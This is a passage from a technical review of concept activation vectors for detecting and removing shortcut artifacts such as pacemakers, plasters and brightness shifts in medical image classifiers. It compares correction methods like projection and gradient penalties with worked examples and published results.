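| ResNet50, block 1 | 0.76 / 0.26 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.92 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.91 |
| ResNet50, block 3 | 0.97 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.86 |
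| ResNet50, block 4 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.91 |
| Transformer, last layer | 0.86 / 0.47 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.83 |

Plasters and rulers are easy to detect at almost every layer, but pacemakers are not. In VGG16, the pacemaker CAV improves greatly up to layer 10 and is slightly worse at layer 13. (The average precisions in different columns are not directly comparable, because they also depend on how common each artifact is.)

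The size of the region each unit responds to probably explains part of the difference. In VGG16, a unit at layer 4 responds to a patch of 14 × 14 pixels, and a unit at layer 10 to one of 92 × 92. A small patch is enough to show the colour of a plaster or the marks on a ruler. It may also contain the bright edge of a pacemaker, but wires and surgical clips have bright edges too. Pooling over the image then discards the information about how the edges fit together.

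Despite its low AUROC, layer 4 must already contain, in some form, whatever layer 10 encodes about pacemakers, because every later layer computes its values from layer 4's output. A linear classifier just can't extract this information from the pooled values. An analyst who tried only layer 4 could wrongly conclude that the network ignores pacemakers.

The best layer also depends on the task. For timestamps in VGG16, layer 4 had the highest average precision, 0.85. But layer 10 was much better when the researchers used the CAVs to outline the timestamps. The overlap, measured as the area shared by the outline and the real timestamp divided by the total area they cover, was 0.60 at layer 10 and 0.26 at layer 4.

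Pedersen and colleagues looked for a similar pattern with drains. They attached 17 linear classifiers at successive depths of MedCLIP's image network, a ResNet50, and concluded that the network picks up drains in late layers and diffuse scanner patterns in early ones. This fits the pacemaker and brightness results above, but the classifiers predicted pneumothorax, not drains. Their confidence rose in the late layers for patients with pneumothorax whether or not they had drains, so much of the rise could come from the disease.

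Pahde and colleagues also ranked images by single units, choosing the best unit at each layer on validation data. The single units usually did worse than CAVs. At layer 10 of VGG16, the best unit for plasters had an average precision of 0.29, compared with 1.00 for the CAV, and the best unit for pacemakers had 0.52, compared with 0.87.

In the last block of ResNet50, however, one unit detected pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.99 and an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.95 and 0.77 for the CAV. A CAV with all its weight on that unit would have matched it, so the layer contained a better direction than the one the SVM found. With 2,048 weights to fit, the SVM may have fitted accidental features of the training images.

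### Missed labels and repeated fitting

These results depend on the artifact labels, some of which are wrong. The radiographs with unlabelled pacemakers mentioned in the first section scored near the 99th percentile of the supposedly pacemaker-free set at layer 10 of VGG16. Even the labels for the controlled artifacts are incomplete. The highest-scoring skin and digestive-tract images without an inserted artifact had natural frames or markings that resembled the inserted ones.

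Missed labels make a good CAV look worse than it is. In the earlier example with 12 images, a clean image ranked above the two with ink, which gave an average precision of 0.58. If that first image turned out to contain ink, the average precision would be 1.

Labels for drains have similar problems. Pedersen and colleagues used manual labels for the pneumothorax cases in NIH-CXR14 and a network's predictions for the rest. Three of the five images they looked at showed a drain but were labelled as having none, though five images are too few to estimate an error rate. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) also uses predicted drain labels. Its detector was 97.1% accurate on held-out images with manual labels, but the paper acknowledges that unchecked predictions on other images may have added errors.

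Pahde and colleagues use a CAV to correct such labels in a loop. The analyst fits a CAV on a small initial artifact set and uses it to rank the images labelled artifact-free. A person inspects a fixed number of the top-ranked images, corrects their labels, and refits the CAV. The loop ends when the labels stop changing.

This loop can make a confound worse even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the initial artifact set has 60 pacemaker patients with cardiomegaly and 40 without. The annotators missed another 20 with cardiomegaly and 40 without, so a complete set would be 50% ill. If the CAV partly points towards cardiomegaly, the missed pacemakers in ill patients will rank higher. Say that the inspector finds all 20 of those but only 5 of the others:

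| Artifact set | With cardiomegaly | Without | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial labels | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After inspection | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Complete labels | 80 | 80 | 50% |

The labels are now more accurate, but the artifact set contains a larger share of ill patients, so the next CAV may point further towards cardiomegaly. The remaining 35 pacemakers rank low, so the loop can end without anyone looking at them.

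Ranking ill and healthy patients separately and inspecting the top of both lists would reduce this problem. Inspecting a random sample of the unlabelled images as well would show roughly how many pacemakers the loop has missed.

The risk is greater when a network's predictions replace human inspection. Kina and Petersen trained a drain detector that had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images. They applied it to CheXpert and, to reduce errors, discarded the images with uncertain predictions. If such a detector relied partly on signs of pneumothorax, discarding uncertain predictions would tend to keep images in which the drain and the disease occur together.

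### Separating the device from the disease

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, assembled a CheXpert subset with a very strong link between devices and disease. The disease is pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, and the artifact is any medical device, including pacemakers:

| | Pleural effusion | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
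| With a device | 2,600 | 350 | 88% |
| Without a device | 260 | 3,456 | 7% |

An ordinary network learned to rely on the devices. When Kumar and colleagues generated images to change its prediction from ill to healthy, the edits removed the device instead of the signs of fluid.

Suppose an analyst uses this subset to fit a difference-of-means CAV for devices. Let $p$ be what a device adds to the activation and $q$ the average difference between ill and healthy patients. By the set-composition formula used for the plasters, the result is

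$$p + (0.88 - 0.07)\,q = p + 0.81\,q$$

If $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular, this CAV is 39° away from the device direction when they are equally long and 68° away when $q$ is three times as long as $p$.

A high AUROC would not expose the error. On this subset, a score that detected pleural effusion perfectly but ignored devices would still have an AUROC of 0.91 for detecting devices, because most patients with devices are ill and most of the others are not. The detector that Kumar and colleagues trained for devices reached only 0.82. Calculating the AUROC separately among ill and healthy patients is a better test, because the effusion score would drop to 0.5 in each group.

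The analyst can remove the disease component by comparing patients within each diagnosis. Let $D$ be the mean activation of patients with a device and $N$ that of patients without one. The stratified estimate is

$$\hat p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_{\text{ill}} - N_{\text{ill}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_{\text{healthy}} - N_{\text{healthy}})$$

With one unit that reacts to devices and another that reacts to effusion, the four group means might be:

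| | With a device | Without a device | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | $(1,\ 1)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| Healthy | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ |

Both differences give the device direction, and so does their average. The ordinary difference of means is $(1,\ 0.81)$.

For plasters, the analyst could compare images with and without the artifact only among nevi, because no other class had plasters. Here both diagnoses include images with and without devices, so the analyst can estimate the device direction in each diagnosis and compare the two. If the directions differ, a device may not have the same effect in both diagnoses, or the devices themselves may differ, for example if the ill patients mostly have drains and the healthy ones pacemakers.

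### The cost of a small group

The stratified estimate is less precise because it depends on two fairly small groups. Suppose a unit's activation has standard deviation $\sigma$ within every group, and treat the images as independent. Among ill patients, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{2600} + \frac{1}{260}} = 0.065\,\sigma$$

Another 2,600 ill patients with devices would reduce this only to $0.064\,\sigma$. Another 260 without devices would reduce it to $0.048\,\sigma$.

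The standard error of the average over both diagnoses is $0.043\,\sigma$, compared with about $0.025\,\sigma$ for the ordinary difference of means. The stratified estimate is therefore about as precise as an ordinary comparison with a third of the images. Cutting every group to 260 images would also balance the diagnoses, but would raise the standard error to $0.062\,\sigma$.

Whether this loss matters depends on the size of the dataset. Take a layer with 512 independent units, and let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular, each of length $2\sigma$. The typical angles between the estimates and the device direction are then:

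| Images | Ordinary difference of means | Stratified estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,666 | 41° | 26° |
| A tenth of each group | 50° | 57° |

With a tenth of the images, the ordinary CAV is closer to $p$, but part of its error still consistently points towards the disease. This can make a network that only detects effusion appear to rely on devices. The stratified estimate's error is random, so across repeated samples of patients it would not consistently favour this conclusion.

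Several radiographs of one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients. Because they all show the pacemaker in the same body, that patient's build and anatomy can influence the CAV. Selecting one image per patient, as Kina and Petersen did for CheXpert, avoids counting the same person repeatedly.

### Hospital, scanner and severity

Comparing patients with the same diagnosis doesn't remove other differences between those with and without a device, such as the presence of further devices. *PCXR-Copilot* (2026) describes 1,000 children's radiographs chosen because they contained devices. Of these, 732 showed wires that hold the breastbone together, 578 a feeding tube through the nose, 354 a chest tube and 136 a permanent pacemaker. At least 310 images must therefore have shown both breastbone wires and a feeding tube. A CAV for pacemakers fitted on such images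 might also represent wires from heart surgery.

The hospital can be another confound. Zech and colleagues found that networks could identify the hospital system from a radiograph, and hospitals also differ in which patients they treat. CheXpert comes from a single hospital, but its patients may have arrived by different routes. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) lists the words most useful for predicting a "support devices" label from clinical text. They include "pacemaker" and "tube", as expected, but "transferred" and "osh", probably short for "outside hospital", ranked above "pacemaker". This suggests that patients with devices have often come from elsewhere, though the evidence is indirect because it concerns text, not activations.

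Portable scanners could introduce a similar difference. Staff use them for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, and the usual position in bed makes the heart look larger. A device CAV could therefore represent the scanner or the patient's position. The closest evidence in these sources concerns the make of scanner. In Pedersen and colleagues' training images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, 0.64% of radiographs from Philips machines showed a pneumothorax, compared with 0.08% of those from another manufacturer's machines. The rates for cardiomegaly were similar, at 9.3% and 8.7%. How strongly the scanner confounds a classifier can therefore depend on the diagnosis.

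The analyst can also stratify by scanner, but the groups become very small. If a tenth of the 260 ill patients without devices had a portable radiograph, that group would contain 26 images. A regression can instead estimate the effects of device, diagnosis and scanner together from all the images. It needs fewer images in each combination, but assumes that each factor adds the same amount to the activation regardless of the others.

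Severity is harder to account for because a label such as "pleural effusion" covers both mild and serious cases. Patients with monitoring leads or several tubes are probably sicker than others with the same label. A drain could also make the disease look milder, because it may have removed most of the air from a large pneumothorax before the radiograph was taken. The within-diagnosis CAV could then include signs of a treated lung as well as the tube.

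Image pairs like those of Weng and colleagues avoid most of these differences, because the original and the edited radiograph show the same patient on the same scanner. The average difference in activations between the original and edited images could serve as a pacemaker direction. But the image generator can reintroduce the confound if it has learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts and changes the heart when it removes the device. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues used only ill patients, with and without the device, to train the classifier that guides the generator, and they restricted the edits to a small area.

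## Brightness shifts in radiographs: what is lost when the direction is removed

A pacemaker takes up a small part of a radiograph, but a difference in brightness between scanners changes every pixel. To create a shortcut of this kind, Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the CheXpert radiographs with cardiomegaly and left all the others unaltered. They trained three networks to detect cardiomegaly, then tested them on unaltered radiographs and on a version of the test set in which every image was brighter:

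| | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, all brightened | False alarms, unaltered | False alarms, all brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 7% | 58% |
| ResNet50 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 9% | 73% |
| Vision transformer | 0.80 | 0.25 | 12% | 97% |

The false alarm rate is the share of patients without cardiomegaly whom the network classified as having it. On brightened images, the transformer misclassified nearly all of these patients.

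The transformer's false alarm rate of 97% and accuracy of 0.25 also imply that about 23% of the test patients have cardiomegaly, provided that the network flagged ill patients at least as often as healthy ones. A program that called everyone healthy would therefore have an accuracy of 0.77. The networks' accuracy of 0.80 to 0.83 on unaltered images is only slightly better, and by the same arithmetic they found about half of the ill patients. If the disease is equally common in the training data, the brightened images made up only about 2% of that data.

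### Finding an artifact that has no outline

Heatmaps have no region to highlight here, so Pahde and colleagues clustered relevance scores from inside VGG16, as they had for the plasters. The brightened radiographs formed a clearly separate group. Inspecting single units was less useful. The two units most involved in predictions for brightened images were hard to interpret because their example images did not make the brightness visible.

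In VGG16's early layers, no single unit encodes the shift well. The best unit at layer 4 detected brightened images barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56), whereas the CAV at the same layer separated them almost perfectly.

A CAV that detects brightened radiographs this well may still represent more than brightness. Every brightened image shows an enlarged heart. If the comparison images come from the rest of the collection, only about 21% of them do, and the set-composition formula used for the plasters gives

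$$p + (1 - 0.21)\,q = p + 0.79\,q$$

where $p$ is the effect of brightening on the activation and $q$ is the average difference between ill and healthy patients.

Removing the CAV from the network can test whether it represents anything besides brightness, but the results are hard to interpret, partly because there are several ways to remove a direction. If the CAV represents only brightness, accuracy should recover on brightened images and stay the same on unaltered ones.

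### Projection, gradient penalty and reactive correction

The simplest method is projection, which Anders and colleagues introduced as projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC). Let $v$ be the CAV, scaled to length 1, and $z$ the mean activation of images without the artifact. Projection replaces each activation $a$ by

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a - v \cdot z)\,v$$

The formula moves the activation along the CAV until its artifact score equals the average score of clean images. The part of the activation at a right angle to the CAV does not change. The analyst inserts the formula as an extra step between two layers and does not need to retrain the network.

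Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) proposed a gradient penalty in *From hope to safety*, under the name RR-ClArC (for "right reason"). It trains the network further with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla h(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and the term in brackets is the directional derivative used for the TCAV score. Training therefore favours a network whose output hardly changes when an activation moves along the CAV. The strength $\lambda$ has no natural scale. On the brightness task, Pahde and colleagues chose 50 for the transformer and 5 trillion for ResNet50 because these values worked best on validation images.

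If the rest of the network is linear, with weights $u$, projection has the same effect as replacing $u$ with $u - (u \cdot v)\,v$, apart from a constant. In this case, a very strong gradient penalty also forces $u$ to be perpendicular to $v$, but training can then choose the perpendicular weights that classify best. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that the penalty can also apply to selected classes. This is useful if a concept is an artifact for one diagnosis and valid evidence for another, because ordinary projection can't treat the two diagnoses differently.

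*Reactive model correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) applies a correction only to images that meet a condition, such as the CAV detecting the artifact or the network predicting a particular class. The original, uncorrected network processes all other images.

Anders and colleagues also proposed a method that does the opposite of projection. It moves every activation to the average artifact score of images *with* the artifact. This method requires further training, because when they added the plaster CAV to the activations, the network classified most of the images as nevi. If the later layers are then trained on activations that all contain a "plaster", the plaster no longer helps them tell the classes apart.

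### A projection along a CAV that is 39 degrees off

A layer with two units can show how projection removes valid evidence. Suppose brightening adds $p = (1, 0)$ to an activation and an enlarged heart adds $q = (0, 1)$. When the comparison images come from the whole collection, the CAV points along about $(1,\ 0.8)$, 39° from $p$. Scaled to length 1, it is $v = (0.78,\ 0.62)$.

The classifier adds the two units and diagnoses cardiomegaly if the sum is above 0.5, so it uses brightness as a shortcut. For simplicity, take the average healthy, unaltered image, $(0, 0)$, as the reference $z$:

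| Patient and image | Activation | After projection | Original score | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unaltered | $(0,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Ill, unaltered | $(0,\ 1)$ | $(-0.49,\ 0.61)$ | 1 | 0.12 |
| Healthy, brightened | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0.39,\ -0.49)$ | 1 | −0.10 |
| Ill, brightened | $(1,\ 1)$ | $(-0.10,\ 0.12)$ | 2 | 0.02 |

Removing the direction eliminates the false alarm for the brightened healthy patient, but also both correct diagnoses. In the unaltered image of the ill patient, the heart unit falls from 1 to 0.61 and the brightness unit falls from 0 to −0.49. The classifier adds the two, so the score drops from 1 to about 0.12. Some effect of brightness also remains, since the two healthy patients still have different activations. With a CAV along $p$ itself, the scores would have been 0, 1, 0 and 1.

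A strong gradient penalty would produce weights proportional to $(-0.8,\ 1)$, which are perpendicular to the CAV. The four scores would then be 0, 1, −0.8 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.1 would classify every row correctly. The retrained network uses the evidence that projection left spread over two units. However, brightening now lowers the score by 0.8. The derivative along the CAV is zero, so a sensitivity test with the same CAV would wrongly indicate that the network ignores brightness.

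### Accuracy before and after correction

Pahde and colleagues corrected all three networks. The first number in each cell is the accuracy on unaltered radiographs and the second is the accuracy when every radiograph is brightened:

| Brightness, CheXpert | ResNet50 | VGG16 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.31 |
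| Projection | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.32 |
| Reactive projection | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.32 |

(The uncorrected networks in this comparison had some extra training without the penalty, so two of their accuracies differ slightly from those given earlier.)

In the two convolutional networks, the gradient penalty nearly closed the accuracy gap between brightened and unaltered images without lowering accuracy on the unaltered ones. Projection also raised accuracy on brightened images, but lowered it on unaltered ones by nine percentage points in ResNet50 and six in VGG16. Pahde and colleagues attribute the loss in VGG16 to collateral damage.

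After projection, ResNet50 reached an accuracy of 0.76 on brightened images and VGG16 reached 0.78, close to the 0.77 that a program would score by calling everyone healthy. These figures could have come from a network that had stopped relying on brightness and diagnosed patients from the heart, or from one that had almost stopped diagnosing cardiomegaly, like the classifier in the two-unit example. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate after correction would distinguish the two.

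Reactive projection restored the original accuracy on unaltered images and did no better than ordinary projection on brightened ones. This makes sense because both methods remove the same direction and differ only in which images they change. If projection erases signs of an enlarged heart, it still does so for patients with brightened radiographs. Reactive projection also depends on recognising the artifact, which is easy for brightness but harder for pacemakers. A sensible approach might be to use a classifier-based CAV to decide which images to correct and a difference-of-means CAV to correct them.

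The same experiment gives a similar picture for the microscope frame, on 20% of the ISIC 2019 melanomas, and the timestamp, on 10% of the HyperKvasir images showing disease:

| | Frame, ResNet50 | Frame, VGG16 | Timestamp, ResNet50 | Timestamp, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.67 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
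| Projection | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| Reactive projection | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.89 |

Projection reduced VGG16's accuracy on skin photographs without a frame from 0.85 to 0.42. For five of the six combinations of convolutional network and artifact, the projected network did worse on clean images than on images with the artifact. If projection only returned artifact scores to the clean average, clean images should need less adjustment than images with the artifact, so projection must have changed something else in the activations too.

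These tables leave out real plasters because the test requires images of every class with the artifact, and the labelled plasters appear only in images of nevi. Pasting plasters onto images of the other classes could supply the missing examples.

### Why the transformer kept its shortcut

The CAV correction methods barely worked in the transformer, even though its CAV also detected brightened images almost perfectly. The gradient penalty reduced the measured sensitivity along the CAV from 0.38 to 0.00, but accuracy on brightened images rose only from 0.25 to 0.31. The network therefore still responded to brightness in a way that the CAV did not represent. It could have used other directions that carry brightness, or responded to large shifts in a way that a derivative at one point doesn't capture.

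The frame shows that the transformer's shortcuts can be reduced. Pahde and colleagues also used a penalty on the gradient at the pixels covered by the artifact, which needs a mask but no CAV. It raised the transformer's accuracy on framed photographs from 0.27 to 0.59, while the CAV methods reached only 0.30 or 0.31. The weak point is thus more likely to be the CAV, or the layer where it acts, than the network's capacity to learn something else. (No such comparison is possible for brightness, because a mask would have to cover the whole radiograph.)

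Sensitivity along the CAV can also mislead in the opposite way, by staying high after a correction has reduced the artifact's effect. Projection raised ResNet50's accuracy on brightened images from 0.44 to 0.76, but the distance of its TCAV score from 0.5 hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.30. A derivative taken through the projection step would be zero by construction, so the researchers presumably measured it on the later layers alone. Projection keeps the artifact from reaching those layers but doesn't change their sensitivity to it. After a correction, the change in the prediction when the artifact is inserted into an image is a more reliable measure than the TCAV score.

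### What removal reveals about the direction

A successful correction does not prove that the CAV is pure. Suppose the earlier example has a third unit, which reacts to the patient's position and which the classifier ignores. If the brightened images also differ in position, the CAV might be $(1,\ 0,\ 0.8)$ instead of $(1,\ 0.8,\ 0)$. It is still 39° away from brightness. After projection, the brightened healthy patient scores 0.39, which is below the threshold, the unaltered ill patient still scores 1, and the brightened ill patient scores 1.39. Every prediction is correct because the other information that the projection removed was about position, which the classifier wasn't using.

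Accuracy can also hide damage because it changes only when a score crosses the threshold. If the classifier's score for an ill patient falls from 3 to 1 and is still above the threshold, the diagnosis stays the same, but a slightly less obvious case might now be missed.

Weakening the heart-size signal by removing the CAV does not prove that the CAV is impure, because the network may encode brightness and heart size in overlapping directions. Suppose brightness lies along $p = (1,\ 0)$ and heart size along $q = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. A CAV along $p$ represents brightness exactly, but projecting it out still shortens $q$ from 1 to 0.8. The overlap may begin in the image. If brightening turns pale areas completely white, the heart's outline could lose contrast, and the true effect of brightening on the activation would include that loss.

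Accuracy can also fall without any loss of evidence. Natural radiographs vary in brightness, and a network may use this variation to interpret other features, such as the density of a shadow. Fixing the brightness component at one value would then give the later layers combinations of activations that did not occur in training. The scores might also shift together, making the old threshold unsuitable. If a new threshold restores the accuracy, the scores still contain the evidence.

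If the brightness shift was inserted artificially, the analyst can investigate why clean accuracy falls by also projecting out the average difference in activations between the brightened and unaltered versions of the same radiographs. If this leaves clean accuracy intact while projecting out the ordinary CAV reduces it, the drop probably comes from what the CAV contains besides brightness. If both reduce accuracy by the same amount, the network's encoding or the projection itself is the more likely cause. Projecting out a few other directions with similar variance would show how much accuracy falls when the removed direction is unrelated to brightness.

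### Classifier weights and the difference of means in correction

The angle between the CAV and the artifact also determines how much of the artifact a projection removes. If the angle is $\theta$, a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the artifact's shift remains along its own direction. This share is 39% at 39°, 75% at 60° and 97% at 80°. A classifier-based CAV can therefore detect an artifact very well even when projecting it out removes almost none of the artifact's shift.

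The timestamp experiments in *Navigating Neural Space* are consistent with this for convolutional networks. When every test image had a timestamp, the uncorrected VGG16 had an accuracy of 0.28. Correcting it with the SVM's CAV raised accuracy to 0.36, and correcting it with the difference of means raised accuracy to 0.69. The artifact and network were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the better-aligned direction also gives the better correction.

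For the vision transformer, the difference of means had no clear advantage, possibly because neither direction contained much of what the transformer used, as seems to have happened with brightness. Comparing the estimators by their effect on the prediction is informative only if correcting along at least one of their directions changes the prediction substantially.

### Correction with very few images

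CheXpert is large enough to provide hundreds of brightened radiographs. The *Reproducibility study* tried projection and the gradient penalty on much smaller datasets, most of them with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the "symmetric" version of a dataset, 98% of one class and 2% of the other had the artifact. In the "asymmetric" version, half of one class and 2% of the other had it. The smallest groups had only eight training images.

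Three of its datasets are close to the cases here. "Squares" contains artificial pictures in which the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose images have a pink or a purple tint. "Follicles" is a set of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with follicle size as the shortcut. The study reports the average group accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of class and artifact:

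| | Uncorrected | Projection | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.5% | 75.1% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% |

The gradient penalty was usually better, in line with the CheXpert results, but it failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17. Projection improved the average on every dataset in the study. The later layers were trained further after the projection, so this differed slightly from the training-free method. The earlier layers had to stay fixed, because otherwise the network could have learned to encode the artifact in a new direction that the projection didn't cover. The study did not include reactive correction, which was too recent.

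Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which does not use CAVs, was the best method overall, with the highest average in six of the nine tests. It generates altered images that change the network's prediction, asks a teacher whether the true class has also changed, and adds the images whose true class is unchanged to the training data.

An improved average can hide a large loss in the common groups. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, projection raised accuracy in the worst group from 9.2% to 62.6%. Every other group was at least that accurate, so the overall average of 72.1% means that the two common groups averaged at most 82%. The same calculation for the gradient penalty gives at most 94%. Before correction, the common groups must have been close to 100%, since the network was 99% accurate on validation images that came almost entirely from them. Some of this loss is expected, because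 the tint helped the network in these groups and a successful correction removes that help.

The results also depended on the artifact labels. When the study replaced the true labels with labels from clustering, the gradient penalty's average on Follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. Projection's average rose slightly, to 78.3%. Choosing the settings was unreliable with the smaller validation sets, because the rarest groups had two images each and one changed prediction in such a group moved the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

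### Artifacts that come in degrees

Background brightness in Squares varied continuously from 0 to 1, and the study split the images into two sets at 0.5. Stain intensity in tissue images also varies continuously, so dividing them into "strong" and "weak" treats two nearly identical images as opposites if they fall on either side of the boundary.

Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) avoided this in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*. They replaced the yes-or-no label with a measurement, such as the size or texture of cell nuclei, and looked for the direction in which it increases. If $t_i$ is the stain intensity of image $i$, the regression concept vector is the $w$ that minimises

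$$\sum_i \big(t_i - w \cdot a_i - b\big)^2$$

This regression predicts stain intensity from the activations, so distractors tilt its direction just as they tilt a linear classifier's. If a graded artifact replaced the timestamp in the two-unit example, the regression would again point along $(1,\ -0.8)$.

For correction, the regression should run the other way and predict the activations from the stain:

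$$v = \frac{\text{cov}(a,\ t)}{\text{var}(t)}$$

Each entry is the average change in one unit's activation when the stain intensity increases by 1. Pahde and colleagues give this formula for labels of 0 and 1, where it reduces to the difference of means, but it works equally well for measurements such as stain intensity. Using the measurements directly also gives a less noisy estimate than converting them to labels. If stain intensity has a bell-shaped distribution and the activations change in proportion to it, splitting the images at the median gives an estimate as noisy as a regression on only 64% of them.

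The assumption of proportional change may fail. Suppose one unit gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 at four equally spaced stain intensities, while another gives 0, 2, 2 and 2 because it has reached its limit. The shift from no stain to the weakest one is $(1,\ 2)$, and the shift to the strongest is $(3,\ 2)$. Their directions differ by about 30°, so no single projection can remove both. An analyst can check for this by fitting one vector to the weakly stained half of the images and another to the strongly stained half, then comparing the two vectors' directions.

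Measuring the artifact also helps when each hospital has its own typical stain. Stain intensity still varies from slide to slide within a hospital, so a stratified estimate like the one for medical devices can rely on that variation alone.

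## Concept labels from text and other models: estimating many directions without hand-made sets

Most of the CAVs described so far came from images that a person had sorted or altered. Sorting takes time, and nobody collects examples of an artifact they haven't thought of. Researchers have therefore tried to get CAVs from generated images, from text, and from labels that another model assigns. These sources let them test thousands of concepts with little effort, but each can add its own confound.

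### Generated pictures of a concept

Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, built a bank of 224 concepts. They used each concept's name to generate 200 pictures of it with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. To fit a CAV, they trained a linear SVM to separate pictures of one concept from randomly chosen pictures of the others.

To find shortcuts, they clustered the training images within each class and combined the clusters into several groups. For each group, they computed how training on it would change the weights of the last layer, and measured how far that change pointed along each CAV. They treated large differences between groups as a sign of an artifact, because they expected real evidence to matter in every group. They then blended pictures of the suspect concept into training images of the other classes without changing the labels, which made the concept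 less useful for predicting the class.

This raised the AUROC from 0.36 to 0.55 on skin photographs selected to strengthen the link between seven artifacts and the diagnosis. The best competing method reached 0.46. Guessing would give 0.5, so 0.55 is only slightly better than chance. The starting score of 0.36 was worse than chance, probably because the artifacts were misleading in the test images.

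The highest-ranked concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", while the artifacts most strongly linked to the diagnosis included rulers, ink and gel bubbles. The bank had no concept for rulers. Wu and colleagues found that the network's features for "stripes" resembled those for rulers, and concluded that "stripes" served as a proxy for rulers. This is plausible, but someone who saw only the word "stripes" might not think of a ruler.

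The style of generated pictures can confound a CAV. Suppose an analyst contrasts generated skin pictures that show a ruler with real photographs that don't. Only the images in the artifact set then have the generator's style, so the difference of means is $p + s$, where $p$ is the effect of the ruler and $s$ is the effect of the style. If $s$ is perpendicular to $p$ and twice as long, the CAV points 63° away from $p$. Wu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by generating both sets, but a generated picture of stripes may still show fabric or wallpaper, which don't belong in a skin photograph.

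*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) compared CAVs from generated images with CAVs from real ones. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.54 to 0.59 across three generators, or an angle of about 55°. Part of this gap may come from the images' content rather than their style. CAVs from generated images also agreed more closely with each other than CAVs from real images did, apparently because the generated images were less varied. Agreement between repeated fits is therefore not evidence that a CAV suits clinical images.

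The analyst can detect a style component by generating skin pictures without a ruler and comparing their artifact scores with those of real ruler-free photographs. If the generated pictures score higher, the CAV probably contains the generator's style. Using the generated pictures as the comparison set would remove much of that style from the CAV.

### From a sentence to a vector

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) needs no example images of a concept. It uses a vision-language model such as CLIP, which converts both images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. The model is trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. A classifier's activations have different axes from these embeddings, so *TextCAVs* fits a linear map $h$ from embeddings to activations and another, $g$, in the opposite direction.

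For an image $x$ with embedding $e(x)$ and activation $a(x)$, training minimises the error in both directions:

$$\|h(e(x)) - a(x)\|^2 + \|g(a(x)) - e(x)\|^2$$

A sentence $t$ has an embedding but no activation, because the classifier can't process text. The researchers therefore convert its embedding to an activation and back, and penalise the difference from the original, $\|g(h(e(t))) - e(t)\|$. They apply the same round-trip penalty to images. The CAV for the sentence is then

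$$v_t = h(e(t))$$

The method uses the last layer before the classifier's linear output. The gradient there doesn't depend on the image, so testing a new sentence requires no images.

They tested the method on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest radiographs with written reports. To create a shortcut, they removed every training patient who had atelectasis (a collapse of part of the lung) but no support device. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from the reports by how strongly each CAV raised the atelectasis score, and read the top 50:

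| | Ordinary training data | Devices in all atelectasis cases |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for atelectasis, ordinary test set | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Top sentences related to atelectasis | 28 | 2 |
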